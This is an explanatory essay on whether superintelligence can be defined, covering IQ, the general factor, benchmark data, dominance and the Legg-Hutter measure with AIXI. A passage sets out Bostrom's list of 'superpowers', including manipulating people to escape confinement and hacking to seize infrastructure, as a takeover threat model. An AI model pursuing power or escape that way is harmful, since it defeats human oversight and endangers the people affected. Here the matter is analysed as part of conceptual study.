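# Is superintelligence a well-defined concept, and how much power would greater intelligence bring?

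## What does superintelligence mean, and what is it supposed to be able to do?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term standard. Most people who use it now mean a machine, an artificial superintelligence or ASI. Companies have put the word in their names, and in 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a law to halt the development of superintelligence. People still disagree about whether the word refers to anything definite enough to measure, or at least to recognise, and about how much such an intellect could do. Writers on the subject often assume that it could talk anyone into anything, invent whatever physics allows and outguess every market.

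### From Good to Bostrom

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea of superintelligence to Irving John Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

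Good opened his essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966 in some listings), by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. That did not happen, but his definition is still used. It sets a very high bar, since the machine has to beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

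Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known name, "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's definition and uses the term for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and our models of the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He suggested it might come through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology.

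Vinge also noticed that "more intelligent than a human" is ambiguous. A mind like ours running at very high speed would have what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would mean having a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation rested on the weak version, although the strong one mattered more. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

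Bostrom's definition of superintelligence changed over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect far cleverer than the best human minds in almost every field, and listed social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The 2014 definition drops that list and compares the machine with "humans", without saying which ones. A later chapter of the same book returns to the best current human minds but requires superiority only across many very general domains, a definition Bostrom acknowledged was still quite vague. These definitions are not equivalent, because a machine could outdo an ordinary adult at nearly everything and still lose to the best surgeon, novelist and negotiator. All of them leave open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, and all exclude programs that excel at only one thing, such as chess.

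### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms to make the notion less vague. A speed superintelligence, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, does everything a human mind does, but much faster. His example is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. At ten thousand times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours.

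A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet, MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth's population of about seven quadrillion would include 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

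In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the collective systems that people form. Bostrom had ruled this out in 1998, arguing that companies and the scientific community are not intellects and do badly at many things a single brain does easily, such as holding a real-time conversation. In 2014 he let collectives count but used the early twenty-first century as the baseline, which again excludes present-day humanity. He granted that we might come close to qualifying by a Pleistocene baseline. Part of the disagreement with Weyl is therefore about which baseline to use, which facts about machines can't settle.

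Quality superintelligence is the hardest of these to define. Bostrom meant a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. Language is the clearest example of a qualitative advantage. Chimpanzees do not master complex language even with intensive training, while humans have used it to build a civilisation. A mind with another faculty as useful as language would surpass ours roughly as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's. Bostrom conceded that the notion is murky, because nobody has experience of minds above the human range and the case for it has to rely on analogy.

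*Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence with baking. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. The guide suggests that "collective" differs from the other two, since adding more minds looks like a means of getting speed or quality rather than a separate way of being intelligent. Bostrom thought that speed helps with long series of steps that must be done in order, while numbers help with jobs that divide into parts. But he expected that any one of the forms could, given time, build the others.

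### AGI, IQ and the general factor

Writers on AI usually put superintelligence at the end of a sequence. It starts with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, perhaps extremely well. Next comes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that machines will pass through the middle of this sequence. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses "strict AGI" for a system whose cognitive abilities match those of a normal human, and points out that designers have no reason to hold back a machine's superhuman abilities just to achieve that match. She proposes a wider term, "hyperintelligent AI", that covers both superintelligence and what she calls savant systems, which have extreme abilities in some respects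 and serious deficits in others. In her view, the chatbots of 2024 were already savants, because they could draw on much of the internet to answer a question in seconds but also made answers up. Hyperintelligent AI therefore already exists by her definition, but whether superintelligence will follow remains open.

IQ cannot measure how far above the human level a superintelligence would be, because an IQ score is a position within the population. Test makers convert the number of correct answers into a score, setting the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. IQ scores are made to follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations up, and about one in 30,000 scores above 160.

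An IQ is therefore a rank, like a finishing place in a race, which shows the order of the runners but not their speeds. An IQ of 150 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 75, because the scale has no true zero and no unit of intelligence. The size of the population also limits how high scores can go. If the curve held all the way up, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and nobody would have a score of 300.

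Psychologists have a more theoretical notion behind the tests, the general factor or *g*. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average at arithmetic and at puzzles about rotating shapes. *g* is the single dimension that accounts for as much of this shared variation as possible, and it is found using a statistical technique called factor analysis. It describes differences among people, so if everyone improved by the same amount on every test, the correlations would stay the same and *g* would not reflect the improvement.

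Neither notion applies easily to something outside the population. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows general intelligence, because the tests at best track some broader capacity in humans. Vinge made a related point in 1993, when he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top mark on any existing written intelligence test.

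### The list of superpowers

Bostrom also wrote that if we learned some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have only a bundle of special tricks for answering test questions. Instead of using a score, he listed six tasks that would matter to a system trying to gain power. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills | What it would be for |
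|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's minds, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting helpers, swaying states, talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
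| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

The table covers all the abilities in the popular picture of superintelligence. Persuasion is the core of social manipulation, invention comes under technology research, and economic gain has its own row. Forecasting, which a system would need to outguess markets, appears among the strategizing skills.

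Bostrom's standard for a superpower is higher than the table suggests. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Outselling the best salesman alive would not be enough. Bostrom also held that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers. That claim can't be tested by looking for a counterexample, because a machine that was bad at persuasion would not count as a full-blown superintelligence. Evidence can still bear on whether anything could have these abilities at such strength, and whether a great deal of general intelligence would be enough to produce them.

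The list also partly answers a common complaint, that writers on superintelligence assert the endpoint and never describe it. Good and Bostrom both defined superintelligence as surpassing people, which gives little idea of what it would be. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, raises a more basic problem and calls it an "embarrassing fact" that we do not understand what we mean by "intelligence". Bostrom's table names definite results, such as persuading a state or making a fortune, but not how a superintelligence would achieve them. He defended this gap by arguing that a superintelligence would probably think of better plans than any human can, so a scenario written by a human shows only the least it could do. His position is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because refuting one scenario does not refute the general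 claim.

### From intelligence to power

Behind the popular picture lies an inference in three steps:

1. Intelligence is something that a system can have more or less of.
2. A system can have far more of it than any human being.
3. More of it brings correspondingly more power over the world.

Bostrom supports the last of these mainly with human history. He argued that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small set of extra mental abilities, so a much larger advantage should have much larger effects. He thought a machine would not need a strong body or an army at first: "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." But he added that an agent's influence depends on its abilities relative to its rivals', which is more careful than claiming that more intelligence means more power.

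People doubt different parts of the idea. Those who see intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, as the psychologist Howard Gardner does, doubt that there is any one thing to have more of, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single ranking would be arbitrary. Others accept that intelligence can be greater or lesser but doubt that machines will surpass us in everything. Schneider allows that there may be areas where AI never surpasses people, possibly including reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. Roger Penrose and John Searle, whose arguments Vinge mentioned, doubted that machines could have minds at all.

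Greater intelligence might not bring much more power, however superintelligence is defined. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice.

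## Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

Calling a machine more intelligent than any human seems to require a scale that can rank both. Several critics deny that such a scale exists. If they are right, the argument that greater intelligence brings greater power rests on a doubtful premise, that a system can have more or less intelligence.

In his Wired essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He complained that people picture intelligence as a single scale like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and plenty of room beyond. If that were right, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for such a ranking, because zoologists have many measures for many kinds of thinking and none that covers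 them all. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, although it is dim in other ways.

Kelly also predicted that AI would turn out like other machines, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He reasoned that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialised ones. But a general machine might lose to specialised machines and still beat people, who face trade-offs of their own. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the charge of meaninglessness. If we can meaningfully deny that any machine will do everything better than we do, then the claim that one will is also meaningful, and that claim is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

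In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) objected to Bostrom's treatment of intelligence as a quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Bostrom wrote equations for how fast a machine's intelligence would grow, which require intelligence to be a number. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought Bostrom's argument depended on it, especially the conclusion that machines would pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory size are single quantities, but we don't know how they relate to intelligence across animals, and they seem to have little to do with differences in intelligence between people.

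James Fodor argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, a measurable quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He says Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion relies on the first sense to establish that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, since people can do that, and on the second to get exponential growth. Fodor finds the same shift elsewhere. Bostrom's list of superpowers relies on the broad first sense, while his claim that a very intelligent machine could have absurd goals is most plausible in the third. Fodor concludes that no single meaning makes every step of Bostrom's argument likely.

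*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, defends Bostrom on the first of these points by noting that he himself called one-dimensionality a simplifying assumption. It also borrows a version of the argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that leaves out the word "intelligence". If systems good at programming can build systems that are better at it, and other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, then all these abilities will grow explosively unless something stops them. This version doesn't need a single scale, but it does assume that the abilities improve together, and Fodor sees no good reason to expect that.

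### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the scale at more length. They reject what they call the linear model, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, in one order from less to more intelligent. The model is about ranking, not the speed of progress, but talk of an intelligence explosion relies on it because a graph of such an explosion needs intelligence on its vertical axis.

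Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure, starts from a similar idea and averages an agent's success over all computable environments. Anyone modeling intelligence as a single number would have to list every type of cognitive task, give each a weight, score the system on each and choose a formula for combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that some other model, about equally plausible as a measure of general intelligence, will always give a very different answer.

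Using humans as the benchmark doesn't help much. What counts as human-level keeps shifting, as it did when machines mastered chess. The standard also favours what our species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, but nobody uses them as the standard. People also achieve their goals only in a narrow range of environments, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. It is also unclear whether vision belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, and leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition.

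Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear model with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is stranger than either, since it did not evolve and has no body to feed. We should therefore expect it to combine abilities and failings that rarely occur together in a person.

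Neither a single bizarre error nor a high IQ score is good evidence about whether a machine has general intelligence. On the linear model, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would show that an image classifier is nowhere near our level. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this disproves human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on images altered too subtly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas's team found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people cannot see.

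The argument that no set of weights for different abilities is privileged is hard to rebut. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep outperforming AI at some things as long as it has a different architecture from ours. This prediction is less secure, because a different architecture makes a different pattern of strengths likely, but a machine with a very odd pattern could still outperform the best human at everything.

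### Why *g* does not supply the scale

The weight given to each cognitive ability would hardly matter if the abilities always went together, because a system ahead on one task would be ahead on the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow Howard Gardner in saying that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, but test data don't support this view well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews a long line of studies in which *g*, a general factor shared across cognitive tests, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

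But *g* is a pattern among people, who share a brain design and an evolutionary history, so it may not hold for a mind built differently. Height and weight are also correlated among people, but that doesn't settle whether a python is bigger than a pony, since the python can be longer and the pony heavier.

Something like *g* appears among language models, and it looks even stronger than the human one. Krakauer analyzed models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, as if they were people's scores on mental tests. One factor explained 90 percent of the variation among the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and interpreted this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same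 thing. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Benchmark correlations* that the median correlation is 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, and uses this to justify a single index of capability.

Krakauer gives several reasons why a population of models is unlike a population of people. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models tend to score higher on every kind of test, which inflates the correlations between tests. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers tune them to known benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is only weak evidence that machine abilities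 are becoming less correlated.

A single scale fails more clearly when it includes both people and models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to add human test-takers to Epoch AI's index. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. One index cannot produce both orderings, so *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four axes. On the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts, although the lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On the axis for fluid intelligence, which is based mainly on the puzzles, human experts were still ahead at the end of August 2026.

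The exact positions are uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. If the recent trend continues, models will reach expert level on the puzzle axis in the spring of 2027. If they pass the experts on every axis, people and machines would fall in the same order on each one.

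### Dominance

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the weight given to each task, and when the weights stop mattering. Suppose there are three tasks, each marked out of 100, and we compare two machines with a human expert.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, third task counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 99 | 95 | 30 | 74.7 | 63.5 |
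| Human expert | 60 | 70 | 90 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Machine B | 99 | 95 | 92 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

With equal weights, Machine A narrowly beats the expert. If the third task counts twice, the expert wins easily. For weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, Machine A's lead before dividing by the total weight is 39*w*₁ + 25*w*₂ − 60*w*₃. If the first two weights are 1, the expert leads once the third exceeds 64/60, or about 1.07, so someone who thinks the third task matters 7 percent more than the others will rank the expert higher.

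The ranking depends on the formula as well as the weights. If the weights are equal but the scores are combined with a geometric mean, which gives a very low score more effect, the expert ranks higher, by 72.3 to 65.6.

Machine B's lead over the expert is 39*w*₁ + 25*w*₂ + 2*w*₃, which is positive for any positive weights. Machine B dominates the expert, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on some, so people can rank it higher without agreeing on how much each task matters. It also wins under the geometric mean, or any other formula in which a higher score on a task raises the total.

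Dominance also avoids the problem with units that IQ scores have. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmark scores and Epoch AI's index have the same problem. Epoch AI set its index's scale by giving the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scores of 130 and 150. A claim of dominance uses only the order of performance on each task, so stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't affect it.

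A superintelligence can therefore be defined without a scale of intelligence, as a system that dominates human beings across the cognitive tasks of interest. This standard is demanding, because a machine fails it by doing worse on even one task, and a longer list of tasks gives more chances of finding such a task. The standard is also harder to meet than the example suggests if the machine has to beat the best person at each task, as in Good's definition, since no single person could match all of those performances.

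Bostrom's wording differs from strict dominance in two ways. "Virtually all" domains allows a few exceptions, and people may disagree about which failures are too unimportant to count, so the definition still requires some weighting. "Greatly exceeds" also requires a larger lead than dominance does, and Machine B's two-point lead on the third task would hardly qualify. One could set a required margin for each task, such as winning 99 of 100 chess games, but dominance does not determine what that margin should be. Dominance also leaves many pairs unranked. Neither Machine A nor the expert dominates the other, so on this approach there may be no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

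### An exam of easy questions

Current AI systems have what people often call a jagged profile, a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for the subhuman ones. They wrote 544 prompts, some with images, in families of four related questions. They built each family from a seed question about one simple skill, and kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. The seed also had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special training, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

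Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100 percent when allowed several attempts. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8 percent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

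Since the team chose questions that some model had already failed, the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They do show that a comparison has to specify what doing "at least as well" means, because the best models have a weakness on this exam under the consistency rule but not under the lenient one. For a task where a single mistake can do serious harm, such as reading a medical chart, consistency seems the better test.

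*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on visual tasks such as counting faces or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6 percent (9 of 85 problems) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task. Claude Fable 5, which was strong at reasoning and programming, solved 3.5 percent. Models newer than the July 2026 exam may do better, but those tested clearly did not match an ordinary adult on every kind of task. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. A single score that averaged the two kinds of result would not accurately describe performance on either kind of task.

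### Large gaps without a scale

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence agree with critics of the concept that intelligence is not a single quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, take this position in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*. They also grant that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they think a complicated, many-sided ability can still differ enormously between two kinds of creature, as intelligence does between humans and chimpanzees. A machine could be that far ahead of us and still have limitations of its own.

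This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of a scale that nothing could greatly surpass us. It also changes the claim, because a system with limitations now only has to be far better than people at whatever decides who gets their way, and a weakness at counting coffee mugs might not matter. Abilities are now weighted by their usefulness for a purpose. MIRI says that Bostrom cares about intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future, so other kinds of intelligence presumably matter less. That is a reasonable way to choose weights, but as MIRI notes, if "intelligence" just means a certain kind of power, the claim that more intelligence brings more power becomes trivial. To learn anything from that claim, we have to measure the abilities separately from the success they are supposed to explain.

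In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose measuring learning instead of performance. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that we seem general only because we do not notice our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player in history, but he is not good at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are limited, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

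Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. They argue that this makes progress easier to assess, because a list of things a system must already be able to do would never end. In the example above, Machine A scored 30 on the third task, but under this definition it could still qualify if it reached 92 after some training.

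"Any task humans can do" is still a dominance condition, applied to what a system can learn instead of what it can do now. Learning speed does not give a single scale either. One system may learn languages in an hour and laundry in a year, while another does the reverse, and ranking them again requires weighting the tasks. The definition also does not limit how slowly a system may learn and still qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. They leave the definition of utility to other work, mentioning economic value and social agreement as candidates. Two people could therefore agree on how fast a system learns every task and still disagree about whether it is an SAI.

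## Is there a mathematical definition of superintelligence?

The definitions discussed so far all require someone to choose which tasks count and how much each one matters. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to replace that choice with a formula. It counts every task that can be written as a computer program and gives simpler tasks more weight. Their formula is the leading candidate for a mathematical definition of superintelligence. Hutter had already described AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure.

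### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter reduced a number of expert definitions of human intelligence to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their notation, π is an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and μ is an environment, which is whatever the agent has to deal with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action.

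One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter thought almost any game, puzzle or practical problem could take this form.

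V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They also require each environment to be computable, which means a program could calculate how likely each of its responses is. No known law of physics violates this condition.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because usually no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition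 needs a reference machine. This has to be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can.

The score is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ. Each result is the agent's expected reward multiplied by the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

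The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same kind of reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

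In simple cases the score ranks agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher, and one that also remembers earlier moves and plans ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is one of infinitely many environments and Deep Blue is useless in the others.

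### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that maximises Υ. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and assigns simpler environments higher probabilities. After each observation it revises these probabilities. It then considers every possible course of future events, works out how likely each one is, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI needs no special rule for balancing exploration against using what it already knows, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward.

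Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To show that a program is the shortest one that produces some result, we would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify all of those. Even if we knew K, working through all possible futures would be hopeless in practice. The score Υ also depends on K, so nobody can calculate its exact value for a person or a chatbot.

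Legg and Hutter did not think this disqualified it as a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no set of tests could rule out every pattern. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter likewise wanted to define intelligence as cleanly as possible before looking for approximate tests.

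"Highest possible score" means the highest weighted average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, and that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark. Which agent scores highest therefore depends on the weights in the average, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

### How a different machine reverses a ranking

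Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents, and that we measure complexity on two different reference machines.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's reward | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Complexity on the first machine | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity on the second machine | 4 | 2 | 3 |

On the first machine the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Agent A scores 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.2875, and agent B scores 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.2375, so A is more intelligent. On the second machine the weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1/8. Now A scores 0.1375 and B scores 0.3875, so B is more intelligent, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

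The choice of machine can change the order, even though computer scientists often treat it as harmless. They do so because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by a limited number of bits. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, but a two-bit change in K changes the weight fourfold, which is enough to reverse the order.

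Real translators would allow much larger changes. If translation adds at most 20 bits in each direction, one environment's weight can rise about a millionfold while another's falls by as much, so the ratio between two agents' scores could shift by a factor of about a trillion. Few translators would be as short as 20 bits, which is two and a half characters of ordinary text.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

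### The dogmatic prior

Eight years later Hutter helped to show how bad the problem can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied what AIXI does under unfortunate choices of prior, the probabilities it gives to environments before it has seen any evidence. They called their most striking construction the dogmatic prior, and it works as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history.
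2. Design an environment that looks just like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent keeps to the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
3. Give this environment nearly all of the prior probability, and divide a small remainder among all computable environments in the usual way. Every environment still has some probability, so this counts as a universal prior, and some universal Turing machine produces it.
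4. Let AIXI act. While it keeps to the policy, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations, so nothing that AIXI sees can make the threat less credible.

Suppose AIXI assigns about 99 percent probability to the threatening environment. If it departs from the policy, it gets no reward in that environment and at most 1 in any other, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and will abandon it only when it has almost nothing to lose.

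A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose an agent earns a reward each time it correctly predicts the next bit, a 0 or a 1, and a policy gets only every third bit right. A farsighted AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy also gets only a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get about half.

A system that only predicts does not get stuck like this, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. A bad choice of machine therefore leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so if it avoids an action because it wrongly expects a bad outcome, it never finds out that it was wrong.

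Leike and Hutter also showed that an AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary version of the measure. We can get a similar result by changing the measure instead of AIXI. AIXI has to take some first action, so we give almost all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some version of the measure. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

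Under this definition, once we fix a reference machine, every agent has a definite score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But Leike and Hutter proved that the definition doesn't specify which machine to use, and that the wrong choice can reverse any conclusion we care about.

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under mild conditions, any measure that adds up weighted performance across environments gives the same results, apart from a constant factor, as performance in one particular environment. This environment picks one of the original environments at random, with chances that match their weights, and then runs it. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a single environment in which to test agents.

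Dominance made weights unnecessary for a limited list of tasks, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently at some point, one environment leads both to that point and then rewards the first forever and the second never, while another environment does the reverse. AIXI therefore doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing. A definition of superintelligence by dominance needs a restricted list of tasks, which Bostrom's definition provides with the words "domains of interest".

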